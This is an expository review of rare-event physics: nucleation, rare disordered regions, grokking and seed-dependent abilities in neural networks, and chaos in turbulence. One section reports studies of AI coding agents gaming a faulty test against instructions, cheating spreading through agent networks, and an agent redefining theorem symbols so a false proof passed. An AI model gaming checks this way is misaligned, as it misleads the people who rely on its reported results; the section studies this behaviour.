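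These methods need a good measure of progress. In *Deriving Reliable Nucleation Rates from Metadynamics Simulations*, Arnold, Daligault and colleagues (2026) used a third method, metadynamics, which adds an artificial energy to push the system out of states it has already visited. They warn against pushing on the average crystallinity of the whole sample, because the sample can reach an intermediate average by forming several small crystals at once, whereas real nucleation passes through a single critical one. Pushing on the crystallinity of a small region produced the right kind of crystal. They then fitted γ and the driving force to the simulated barriers at one temperature. The classical formula with these fitted values correctly predicted rates at other temperatures, so its form can work well even where its usual inputs, taken from large samples, do not.

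### Predicted and measured rates

With those usual inputs, the theory has often failed badly. *Classical theory of nucleation applied to condensation of a Lennard-Jones fluid* (Wu and Philippe, 2024) cites experiments on the condensation of argon vapour in which the predicted rate was wrong by 11 to 26 orders of magnitude. If the whole error lies in the barrier, the barrier is wrong by 25 to 60 kT.

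Some of the error comes from approximating the driving force. Theorists usually treat the vapour as an ideal gas, which makes the driving force per molecule kT ln S, where S is the vapour's pressure divided by its equilibrium pressure with the liquid. Wu and Philippe instead calculated the driving force from accurate equations of state and compared the results with large simulations of a Lennard-Jones fluid, a standard model of simple atoms such as argon. At an S of about 1.6, where the critical droplet has more than 100 atoms, the usual theory predicted rates about 10,000 times too high, and the better driving force removed nearly all of the error without any fitted constants. At higher S, the classical theory still gave rates that were too low. They tested the correction only against simulations, so it does not by itself explain the argon experiments.

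Wu and Philippe (2026), in *Nonclassical condensation pathways revealed by the multivariable theory of nucleation*, dropped the assumption that a new droplet has the density of ordinary liquid. In their simpler model, the surface tension γ is proportional to the square of the density difference between droplet and vapour, so reducing this difference by 20 per cent lowers γ by 36 per cent. The barrier varies as γ³/Δg², where Δg is the driving force, so it falls unless Δg also drops by almost half. At high supersaturation, droplets therefore form more easily if they start out less dense than the liquid. A second model also lets the width of the droplet's surface vary. In both models, the barrier goes to zero, as it should, near the density at which the vapour becomes unstable even to small disturbances, whereas the classical barrier does not.

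Both models, again without fitted constants, predicted simulated rates far better than the classical theory, whose rates were several orders of magnitude too low. But the simpler model matched the rates very well even though it underestimated the density at the droplet's centre. A correct rate is therefore weak evidence that a theory describes the droplet correctly. The comparison covers only one model fluid at one temperature.

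Hard spheres should be an easier case, because their only interaction is that they cannot overlap. Plastic balls suspended in a liquid come close to this ideal, and they crystallize when packed tightly enough. Yet at low supersaturation, the nucleation rates measured by light scattering exceed the simulated ones by more than 10 orders of magnitude. This discrepancy is especially troubling because much of chemistry and biophysics uses the same rare-event simulation methods.

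Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues (2025), in *The Free-Energy Barrier of Precritical Nuclei in Hard Spheres*, tested the barrier itself. They used balls two micrometres across, large enough to follow individually under a microscope. Such balls take about 10 seconds to diffuse by their own radius, so waiting for a critical crystal was out of the question. Instead they counted small crystals that form and dissolve all the time. If a share P(n) of the sampled particles corresponds to crystals of n particles, the free energy of such a crystal is

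ΔG(n) = −kT ln P(n).

The measured free energies agreed with simulation when the balls filled 49.5, 50.5 or 52 per cent of the volume, a range that covers much of the disputed region. At 53 and 54 per cent they differed by about kT, which would change the rate by a factor of only about 3. Changing the rate by ten orders of magnitude would require a difference of 23 kT. Kürten and colleagues did not measure the top of the barrier, so a larger difference could still build up in bigger crystals. They suspect that the earlier experiments misjudged how tightly the balls were packed, which is plausible because the rate depends so steeply on packing. *Comment on "The elusive fluid-and-crystal coexistence state"* (2026) notes that even in simulations, slightly looser packing makes the wait for a crystal drastically longer.

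*Local composition fluctuations act as precursors for crystal nucleation* (2025) describes the discrepancy as persistent. It also reports that spheres of varying size nucleate at different rates from spheres of equal size, even after correcting for how the variation changes the packing fraction at which freezing begins. Real plastic balls always vary somewhat in size, by 4 per cent in the microscope experiment, so an effective packing fraction may not be enough to predict their nucleation rate.

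Beneduce and colleagues tried to test the classical theory without relying on exact rates. They designed model particles with sticky patches that can form three crystals with the same number and type of bonds, the same bulk free energy and, within about 3 per cent, the same surface tension. The classical theory predicts that all three nucleate equally often. In three sets of simulations totalling 1,500 runs, the crystal with the largest repeating unit formed 108 times, the next 32 times and the third once. The orientation of neighbouring particles in the liquid resembled that in the most frequent crystal, so local order in the liquid probably decided the outcome.

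For the two more frequent crystals, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Their barriers differed by only about kT, and a 3 per cent difference in surface tension changes a barrier by 9 per cent, which is more than kT for any barrier above 11 kT. The argument that their surface tensions are equal therefore rests more on the design of the particles than on the measurement. The near absence of the third crystal is harder to explain by such a small difference in surface tension. Beneduce and colleagues quote the chemist David Oxtoby's remark that agreement to within several orders of magnitude counts as "a major success" in nucleation theory.

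### Rare regions frozen into a material

A rare arrangement can also be permanent. In a magnet with randomly missing atoms, some regions happen to have no gaps. The gaps lower the magnet's overall critical temperature, but a region without them can order at the higher critical temperature of the pure material. Between the two temperatures, the magnet has no overall magnetization but contains small ordered islands. Robert Griffiths proved in 1969 that these islands make the free energy singular throughout this range. Physicists call their consequences Griffiths effects.

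The contact process, a simple model of an epidemic, shows most clearly how rare regions slow a system down. Active sites on a lattice activate their neighbours and become inactive at random. Removing enough sites or links makes the activity die out overall. If a fraction p of the sites is missing, a given region of V sites is intact with probability

(1 − p)ⱽ = e^(−cV), with c = −ln(1 − p).

Activity inside a large intact region dies out only if almost all of its sites become inactive at about the same time. That is a rare fluctuation, so the region stays active for a time that grows exponentially with its size, as τ₀e^(aV), where τ₀ and a are constants. After a time t, only regions with V greater than ln(t/τ₀)/a are still active. Their share is

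e^(−c ln(t/τ₀)/a) = (t/τ₀)^(−c/a).

The two exponentials combine into a power law. *Multicritical behavior of the diluted contact process* derives it this way for missing links, and *Contact process with simultaneous spatial and temporal disorder* (2022) finds the same kind of decay with a fuller calculation.

With 10 per cent of the sites missing, c is 0.105. If a is 0.21, the activity falls as 1/√t. After a million τ₀, about a thousandth of it remains, in regions of at least 66 intact sites. Ordinary exponential decay with a time constant of τ₀ would reach that level after only 7 τ₀. The average number of missing sites is therefore enough to predict that the activity dies out, but how long this takes depends on the rare intact regions.

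Ordinary magnets relax somewhat faster than this. To reverse an ordered region of side L, thermal motion has to push a wall between up and down spins across it. In three dimensions the energy of the wall grows as L², so the region's lifetime grows exponentially with L² and not with its volume. At time t the surviving regions have an L² of at least order ln t, and hence a volume of order (ln t)^(3/2). The magnetization left in the islands therefore decays as

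exp(−C (ln t)^(3/2)),

where C is a constant. This is faster than any power of t but much slower than an exponential, as *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013) explains. Near absolute zero, in magnets where quantum tunnelling reverses the spins, every spin in the region has to flip. The lifetime then does grow exponentially with volume, and the power law returns.

The islands hardly affect a classical magnet's equilibrium properties. An island's response to a weak field grows as the square of its number of spins, so an island of 200 spins responds 40,000 times as strongly as one spin. But with 10 per cent of the atoms missing, the probability that a given set of 200 sites is intact is only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. As of 2013, no known experiment had detected the islands' contribution. Rare regions dominate an observable only if each one's contribution grows exponentially with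 its size.

The usual RG test for disorder can miss rare regions. A. Brooks Harris argued in 1974 that disorder is irrelevant at a critical point if dν is greater than 2, where d is the dimension and ν the exponent of the correlation length. In blocks as large as the correlation length ξ, the local critical temperature varies by an amount proportional to ξ^(−d/2), while the distance from the transition is proportional to ξ^(−1/ν). As ξ grows, the variation shrinks faster than the distance if dν exceeds 2. For the three-dimensional Ising model dν is 1.89, so missing atoms change the exponents, and ν rises from 0.63 to about 0.68. This test uses only the average strength of the disorder. *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and non-equilibrium phase transitions* points out that calculations treating disorder as a small correction miss rare regions entirely. Vojta (2018), in *Disorder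 in quantum many-body systems*, describes a class of transitions at which the disorder vanishes under coarse-graining and the critical exponents are those of the pure system, but rare regions still produce power laws near the transition.

Rare regions can even spread the transition over a range of temperatures. In a random stack of strongly and weakly magnetic layers, a thick slab of strong layers extends indefinitely in two directions, so it can become magnetic on its own. Different slabs do so at different temperatures, so the stack's magnetization grows gradually as the stack cools. In one simulation just below the critical temperature of a material made only of strong layers, a single slab had become magnetic while the rest of the stack had not.

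Vojta considers an alloy of nickel and vanadium perhaps the most convincing experimental case of power laws from rare regions. Pure nickel is magnetic up to 627 K, but replacing between 11 and 12 per cent of it with vanadium removes the magnetism even near absolute zero. Just above that concentration, theory predicts that the response to a weak field varies with temperature as T^(λ−1), and the magnetization with the field H as H^λ. Experimenters have observed both power laws. The same exponent λ governs both, so this is a stricter test than fitting one power law. *Quantum Griffiths phase in the kagome Kondo lattice CeRh0.9Pd0.1Sn* (2025) reports similar but weak power laws in a cerium compound and attributes them to rare magnetic regions. That explanation is less secure, because such regions are usually ferromagnetic, while neighbouring spins in this compound tend to point in opposite directions.

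## Neural networks: sudden transitions in training and in groups of agents

Supercooled water stays liquid for a long time and then freezes quickly. Similarly, a network's accuracy on a task can stay flat for thousands of training steps and then jump. But a sudden jump alone is weak evidence of nucleation, because a quantity that drifts smoothly past a threshold can also cause one.

Nucleation has four more specific signs: a metastable state, a critical size, random waits, and a shorter wait when someone adds a seed crystal. The chance of nucleation per unit time is roughly constant, so the standard deviation of the waits is about as large as their mean. A random seed in machine learning is the number a program uses to generate a run's starting weights and the order of its training data, and is unrelated to a seed crystal.

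### Grokking as a first-order transition

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, for example adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later, they suddenly began to get the new ones right too, which Power and colleagues called grokking. Grokking often depends on weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

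In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) placed grokking in the same class of transitions as freezing. They calculated the distribution of a network's weights after noisy training reaches equilibrium. The probability that one neuron's weights have overlap Φ with a pattern in the task is proportional to exp(−d S(Φ)), where d grows with the size of the system. With little data, S is lowest at Φ = 0, so the most likely overlap is zero. With more data or less noise, a second minimum at non-zero Φ becomes equally low, and the weights of some neurons shift to that overlap. In ensembles of 200 networks, the pattern began to appear in the output at about the predicted noise level, and the change was sharper in larger networks.

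Rubin and colleagues call the neurons that have moved "droplets", but they note that the word has no spatial meaning here. These droplets have no surface, so the argument that gives a crystal its critical radius does not apply to them. The theory describes equilibrium, so it does not predict how long a network trains before the transition starts.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a true transition. They trained networks on addition modulo primes up to 397, with 50 random seeds per condition, and measured how strongly the final activations concentrate in a few directions. The change, at a training share of about 40 per cent of all possible sums, became sharper as the prime grew. The variation between seeds also kept growing instead of levelling off, which favours a transition over a smooth change. For the largest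 primes, one statistic suggested a first-order transition. But near such a transition the runs should split into two groups, and they found only one, so they left the type of transition open.

### Crossing a barrier or drifting

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) measured escape times directly in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a 170-weight linear network, whose minima and barriers can be calculated, on data with two patterns. From random starting weights, the network learned both patterns in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. When started in a metastable state that captured only one pattern, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly.

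The noise that drives the escape comes from estimating each training step from a small batch of examples. Ersoy and Wiesner treat the ratio of the learning rate, which sets the step size, to the batch size as a temperature. The logarithm of the escape time should then rise linearly with the inverse of the learning rate. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, a straight line explained 99 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence for a barrier, but they had trapped this network on purpose. The randomly started network was never trapped, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary grokking begins in a trapped state.

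Waiting times in ordinary grokking look much more regular. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks in 384 configurations and repeated ten of them with five random seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8 per cent of the mean and never more than 18 per cent, whereas a transition occurring at a constant rate would give about 100 per cent. Kataria also fitted a Weibull law to all the runs together and found an exponent of 1.4, slightly above the 1 of a constant rate, but that fit mixes different configurations. A scatter of 8 per cent within one configuration corresponds to an exponent of about 15. However, Kataria used the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise that could carry a network over a barrier. The result therefore counts against a constant rate in these runs but can't rule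 out noise-driven escape in others.

Weight decay seems to push a network steadily off the plateau that precedes grokking. Yang (2026) found in *Feature Lottery?* that the time spent on this plateau falls as the −1.23 power of the weight decay, and that none of three runs without weight decay left it. In Yang's account, the initial state becomes unstable within about 40 steps, and the network then takes thousands more to move visibly away from it. An unstable state has no barrier around it, so although Yang calls the plateau metastable, it is not metastable in the sense that supercooled water is.

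*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) also supports drift. It treats grokking as the moment when a smoothly decaying quantity reaches a threshold, and an exponential curve fits that decay closely in most runs. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, at one learning rate, the loss landscape changed about 16,800 steps before grokking, which occurred at step 18,500. If grokking were an escape at a constant rate, there would be no warning of when it would happen, though a signal this early may only mark the start of the plateau. Another account compares grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) says that proponents of the glass account found no bottleneck in the number of accessible states between memorizing and generalizing.

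### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Some abilities appear in one training run but not in another that differs only in its random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but the most common accuracy jumped once most runs succeeded.

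They found the same split in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model. They randomized its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and trained each copy further on a data mixture containing 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. In the version with half a billion weights, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the version with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25 per cent or higher. The split in the smaller model also appeared in the loss, so it was not caused by scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

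A split between runs at the end of training is compatible with nucleation but does not show it. Suppose 60 per cent of runs lack an ability when training stops. If every run has the same constant chance of gaining the ability at each step, doubling the training time should cut that share to 36 per cent. If each run has already settled permanently into one of two solutions, the share should stay at 60 per cent.

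In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some models seem to have settled on the wrong rule rather than being slow to learn the correct one. The researchers trained 80 models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most of the six-layer models then applied the correct rule to new sentences, but some applied the simpler one throughout. The simpler rule already gives the right answers on the training examples, so further training may not lead these models to the correct one.

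Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when an ability appears during training. They used saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly at very different steps, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Ten runs per size are too few to tell a constant rate from a changing one.

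Differences between random seeds could come from the starting weights or arise during training. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, tested this with a model of 11,856 weights by repeating runs with the same starting weights and data order and changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the rounding of sums. In 49 of 300 comparisons, one run grokked and the other did not, so the starting weights do not always decide the outcome. The overall success rate showed no detectable change.

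The waits were still fairly regular. On an easier task, all ten of Ootani's runs grokked, between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. If the runs had escaped at a constant rate from the start, the longest wait would typically have been dozens of times the shortest.

### Waiting for the missing parts

The clearest evidence for a constant rate comes from Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*. Dong trained small language models on artificial tasks in which the answer depends on several tokens at once, with 60 random seeds in each setting. In the easiest setting, the standard deviation of the waiting time was 7 per cent of the mean, much as in Kataria's experiments. In the two hardest, the waits after an initial delay were nearly memoryless, with fitted shape parameters of 1.2 and 1.3, where 1 means a constant rate. The rate in hard settings also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attention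 heads, the units that draw information from other tokens. Similarly, a larger volume of water has more places where ice can start to form. If waits are random only when the barrier is high, one study could find regular waits and another random ones without contradiction.

Dong also tested the effect of a head start. In one task, the model had to say whether a set of chosen bits contained an odd or even number of ones, which it cannot do better than chance without using every one of them. Models that learned a three-bit task from nothing took a median of 4,550 steps. Models that already used two bits of a five-bit task, and so also had three left to learn, took about 5,400.

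Ready-made parts shorten the wait, as a seed crystal does. But there is no critical size beyond which growth continues by itself, because a network that uses four of the five bits gains nothing until it also uses the fifth. The barrier depends on how many parts are missing, and Dong found no added penalty for larger circuits.

Dong's results also conflict with Ersoy and Wiesner's notion of temperature. None of the six training settings that Dong tested, including learning rate and batch size, behaved like a temperature, partly because the noise from small batches depends on the state of the network. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so the straight line in Ersoy and Wiesner's data may appear only for their kind of trap.

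Dong's own data suggest that the wait is regular in full-size language models. In five Pythia models, the ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared at about 1.24 times the step at which a simpler component of it appeared. This factor predicted the timing in six further models with a median error of 5 per cent. The median error would be about 12 per cent if, once the component had appeared, the full ability had the same chance of appearing at every step. However, six models is a small sample.

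Other head starts work too. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), a large network grokked without delay when its starting weights included the embedding, the table of numbers that represents each token, from a smaller network that had generalized only partly. Baherwani and colleagues made an artificial task learnable almost at once by biasing the attention heads towards the correct tokens. This bias provides much more than a seed crystal does, because it supplies the whole pattern that the network has to find. A head start would also shorten a steady drift, so faster learning alone does not show that nucleation occurred.

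### Cheating among agents

Groups of agents provide a more literal example of a growing cluster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated when the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when they saw only honest work.

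A critical size would mean that one cheat has little effect while several together tip the group. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example accounts for most of the effect, which is the opposite of a threshold. Three cheats raised the rate for gpt-5.6-terra to 68 per cent, but would have raised it to 89 per cent if each further cheat had independently had the same effect as the first. The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

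Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' previous work but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the rest rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

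The planted agent cannot have caused all of this cheating. Its six neighbours made up at most 3 per cent of the 191 agents that were free to choose, yet 11 per cent cheated in the first round after its cheat. Vaid notes that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. One reason may be that they had seen honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record.

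If agents needed to see several cheaters before joining in, cheating should spread better in clustered networks, where a cheater's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. It reached 26 per cent of agents in clustered networks and 34 per cent in randomly connected ones. This points towards ordinary contagion, although the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

The other signs of nucleation are weak or missing. The honest state did not always last long. When Vaid told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The experiments did not measure whether the wait for a first cheat has a constant rate. One cheat does speed up the spread, but so does one infected person in an epidemic. The contact process is therefore a better comparison than freezing. Whether an epidemic grows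 depends on how many others each case infects on average, and there is no minimum number of cases below which an outbreak must shrink. Warnings from honest agents fit this picture, since they held the share of cheaters at 12 per cent instead of 30. The spread also depends heavily on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

One could test directly for a critical size by planting groups of 1, 7 and 19 adjacent cheaters, replacing them with ordinary agents after one round, and seeing whether small clusters die out while large ones grow. Vaid's planted agent kept cheating throughout, so its cluster could never disappear.

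Agents outside such experiments often share work with everyone at once, so a cluster of cheaters has no edge at which it could grow or shrink. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent redefined the symbols in a theorem so that a false proof passed the checker. The system saved accepted proofs to a common library, where other agents found them. It is also hard to tell how much of the cheating comes from exposure to other agents' exploits. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents that shared exploits on a message board would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

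## Chaos and the growth of small errors

Supercooled water freezes only after a rare large disturbance, but in a chaotic system almost any disturbance, however slight, grows until it changes the outcome. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in the early 1960s, when he tried to repeat part of a computer run of a simple weather model by typing in numbers from the middle of an earlier printout. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the new run began like the old one but drifted away from it, and after about two months of simulated weather the two no longer resembled each other. The computer stored six digits but printed only three, so Lorenz had typed in rounded numbers. The American Physical Society gives the example of .506127 printed as .506, an error of one part in 4,000.

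### Three equations that never repeat

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed the same behaviour in a much smaller model, a layer of fluid heated from below:

X′ = −10X + 10Y

Y′ = 28X − Y − XZ

Z′ = XY − (8/3)Z

The primes denote rates of change. X is the strength of the overturning motion, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. The number 28 is the heating as a multiple of the minimum needed to set the fluid moving. The fluid can overturn steadily in either direction, but above a heating of 24.74 both steady motions are unstable. In Lorenz's run, the solution circled one of them in widening loops, crossed to the other, and kept switching at irregular intervals.

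Lorenz also gave a general reason why such a solution must be unstable. It stays within a bounded region, so it eventually returns very close to a state it has already visited. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier path and keep nearly repeating itself. A solution that never settles into repetition must therefore amplify small differences. The argument does not cover solutions still approaching their long-run behaviour.

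The growth rate can be read off from the peaks of Z, one for each loop. Lorenz found that the height of each peak almost exactly determines the height of the next. If M is the height on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is roughly

M → 2M if M is below ½, and M → 2 − 2M if it is above.

Both branches double any small difference, so an error of one thousandth of the range grows as large as the whole range in ten loops.

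Errors grow in only some directions. In each unit of time, the volume of any small region of states shrinks to about a millionth of its size (a factor of e^(−13.7)). A small ball of possible starting states flattens into a very thin sheet, but the sheet keeps stretching.

### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If they start a distance δ apart and are δ(t) apart at time t, then

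λ = lim (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ),

where δ goes to zero first and t then goes to infinity. A positive λ means that a small error grows as δe^(λt). If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ gives the prediction horizon

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

Halving the initial error adds ln 2/λ to the forecast horizon, however small the error already is. In Lorenz's table of peaks, the loops after the first switch last about 0.76 time units on average. If each loop doubles the error, λ is about 0.9. A forecast then lasts about 7.6 time units with an initial error of one in a thousand, and about 15 with an error of one in a million.

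In his 1972 talk on the butterfly effect, reprinted as Lorenz (2020), Lorenz said that small errors in the large features of the weather double in about three days. If this were the only limit, making observations twice as accurate would extend forecasts by three days, and making them a thousand times as accurate would extend forecasts by a month.

But the formula assumes that both δ and Δ are very small. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption makes the formula almost useless for turbulence. The Lyapunov exponent λ describes the fastest motions, those of the smallest eddies that viscosity allows. In the lower atmosphere these eddies are about half a millimetre across and turn over in about 0.02 seconds, so λ is about 50 per second. Gaining one minute of prediction from the exponential stage would require reducing the initial error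 by a factor of about 10^1,300.

### Errors that spread from small eddies to large ones

Lorenz (1969) went further in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposing that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In such a fluid, two states that differ by a small error would become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the error could not extend that time.

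Valadão and colleagues give a simple version of the argument, due to Douglas Lilly. As before, ε is the rate of energy dissipation per unit mass. Eddies of size ℓ have speeds of about (εℓ)^(1/3), so they turn over in a time

τ = ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3).

Halving the size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Suppose that an error confined to eddies of one size spoils the eddies twice as large within about one turnover time of the larger ones. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest, whose turnover time is τ₀, after

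τ₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7 τ₀.

The sum is finite because the early steps take almost no time. Perfect knowledge of every eddy larger than an eighth of the maximum size gives 75 per cent of this horizon, and extending that knowledge down to a thousandth of the maximum size gives 99 per cent.

The same result follows from a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. An error δ in velocity grows at about the turnover rate of the eddies whose speed is δ, and this rate is ε/δ². The horizon is then proportional to Δ² − δ², which approaches a limit as δ goes to zero. The two laws respond very differently to better observations:

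| Initial error, as a share of the tolerated error | Horizon with exponential growth | Horizon in turbulence, as a share of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 doubling time | 75% |
| 1/4 | 2 doubling times | 94% |
| 1/8 | 3 doubling times | 98% |
| 1/1,024 | 10 doubling times | 99.9999% |

Valadão and colleagues found both laws in simulations of a shell model, which reduces turbulence to one velocity for each eddy size, with each size half the one before. Errors smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies grew exponentially. Larger errors, of size δ, grew at a rate proportional to 1/δ², and lowering the viscosity a hundredfold did not change that rate.

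The finite limit depends on how energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. If the energy at wavenumber k (the inverse of eddy size) falls as k^(−p), the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large varies as k^((p−3)/2). *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), from the European weather-forecasting centre ECMWF, notes that the sum of these times converges only if p is less than 3. In three-dimensional turbulence p is about 5/3. If p were 3, every doubling of eddy size would take equally long, and each halving of the smallest observed scale would again add a fixed time to the forecast range.

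The main weakness of Lorenz's calculation is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a 5/3 spectrum. This is the primary objection that *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* sets out to address.

Real forecasts may also be limited by errors in large eddies rather than small ones. In sets of simulations of two winter storms, each started from slightly different conditions, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, and they concluded that such errors may often limit regional forecasts. Large eddies contain so much more energy that a slight error in them matters as much as complete ignorance of small ones. In turbulence, an eddy one kilometre across moves ten times as fast as an eddy one metre across, so a 10 per cent error in its speed equals the whole speed of the smaller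 eddy.

### Thermal noise in a model of the lower atmosphere

Even a perfect measurement of the wind would leave out the random motion of the air's molecules. Bandak and colleagues asked whether this motion alone could make turbulence unpredictable. The standard way to include it is to add a random stress to the equations of fluid flow. With lengths and speeds measured in units of the largest eddies, the strength of this stress is

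Θ = 2νk_BT/(ρL⁴U³),

where ν is the kinematic viscosity, k_B Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and ρ the density of the air. For eddies of size L = 1 km with a speed U of 3.4 metres per second, Θ is 2.6 × 10^(−39). The random term in the equations is proportional to the square root of Θ, about 5 × 10^(−20), and fluid dynamicists normally drop it.

Simulations of the full equations with thermal noise have reached Reynolds numbers of only about 500, compared with 2 × 10⁸ in the lower atmosphere. Bandak and colleagues therefore used a shell model with up to 40 eddy sizes. They started many runs from exactly the same state, gave each run different noise, and measured how much the velocities at each eddy size varied between runs.

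The spread grew in three stages. At first the noise accumulated independently at each size. Then differences grew exponentially among the smallest eddies. Finally a front of randomness moved from small eddies to large ones, as Lorenz had proposed. For eddies larger than about 10 centimetres, the time until the spread was comparable to the typical energy at that size was

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3),

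or 3.4 turnover times, close to the 2.7 of the simple sum. They take ε to be 0.04 m²/s³ in the lower atmosphere. For an eddy of one kilometre, ε^(−1/3) is 2.92 and ℓ^(2/3) is 100, so t is 3.4 × 2.92 × 100 = 994 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

| Eddy size | Turnover time | Time until thermal noise randomizes the eddy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.6 s | 2 s |
| 1 m | 3 s | 10 s |
| 10 m | 14 s | 46 s |
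| 100 m | 1 min | 3.6 min |
| 1 km | 4.9 min | 17 min |

The strength of the noise hardly affects these times. At the scale of the smallest eddies, thermal velocities are about one six-thousandth of the eddies' speed. By Bandak and colleagues' estimate, the exponential stage closes this gap in about 0.02 × ln 6,000, or 0.17 seconds. Noise a million times weaker would add only about 0.3 seconds to the 17 minutes.

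The formula does not extend to weather systems, because motions on their scale are not three-dimensional turbulence with the same ε. For a size of 1,000 kilometres it would give about 28 hours, yet forecasts of such systems remain useful for days longer. The coefficient of 3.4 comes from a specially chosen, perfectly regular starting state. When Bandak and colleagues started from a state taken from the model's own turbulence, randomness spread in a similar way but followed the power law only roughly.

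In a control without noise, all runs from the same starting state were identical, so the noise was necessary for the final spread. But at the size examined most closely, the noise's direct effect was 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the spread, so it did not produce the spread directly.

Valadão and colleagues also tested the butterfly effect with a disturbance confined to scales below the smallest eddies. Viscosity weakened the disturbance by several orders of magnitude before it began to grow. When they included thermal noise, it weakened only to the level of the noise. A butterfly's flap at that scale could therefore become indistinguishable from the random motion of the molecules.

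### Why randomness can outlast its cause

As the Reynolds number rises, both viscosity and thermal noise become negligible in the equations. In spontaneous stochasticity, the outcomes keep a finite spread in the limit where both vanish, instead of becoming certain.

The motion of two specks of dust in turbulent air shows how this is possible. Lewis Fry Richardson reported in 1926, from data on balloons, that the mean square separation grows as the cube of time. Velocity differences in turbulence vary as the cube root of distance, so in suitable units the separation r obeys

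dr/dt = r^(1/3).

If the specks start at the same point, r = 0 for all time is a solution. But r = (2t/3)^(3/2) is also a solution, and it gives Richardson's law. The equation alone does not determine whether the specks separate. Viscosity removes the ambiguity by making the velocity difference proportional to r at very small distances, so specks that start together stay together. But any noise separates them slightly, and the flow then carries them apart.

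The result depends on the order of limits, as it does for energy loss at vanishing viscosity. If the noise vanishes first, the specks never separate, but if viscosity vanishes first, they separate at a rate that doesn't depend on the noise. The same reasoning applies to the flow as a whole, because the equations without viscosity can have many solutions from one starting state, as mathematicians have proved for a large class of rough starting states. Bandak and colleagues estimate that noise causes spontaneous stochasticity unless it shrinks faster than about e^(−√Re). For the lower atmosphere this threshold is around 10^(−6,600), far below the strength of thermal noise.

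### Tests beyond the first shell model

The existence of many solutions does not prove that noise selects among them at random in a real fluid. Bandak and colleagues say that their result rests on a shell model and that it remains an open question whether real fluids behave this way.

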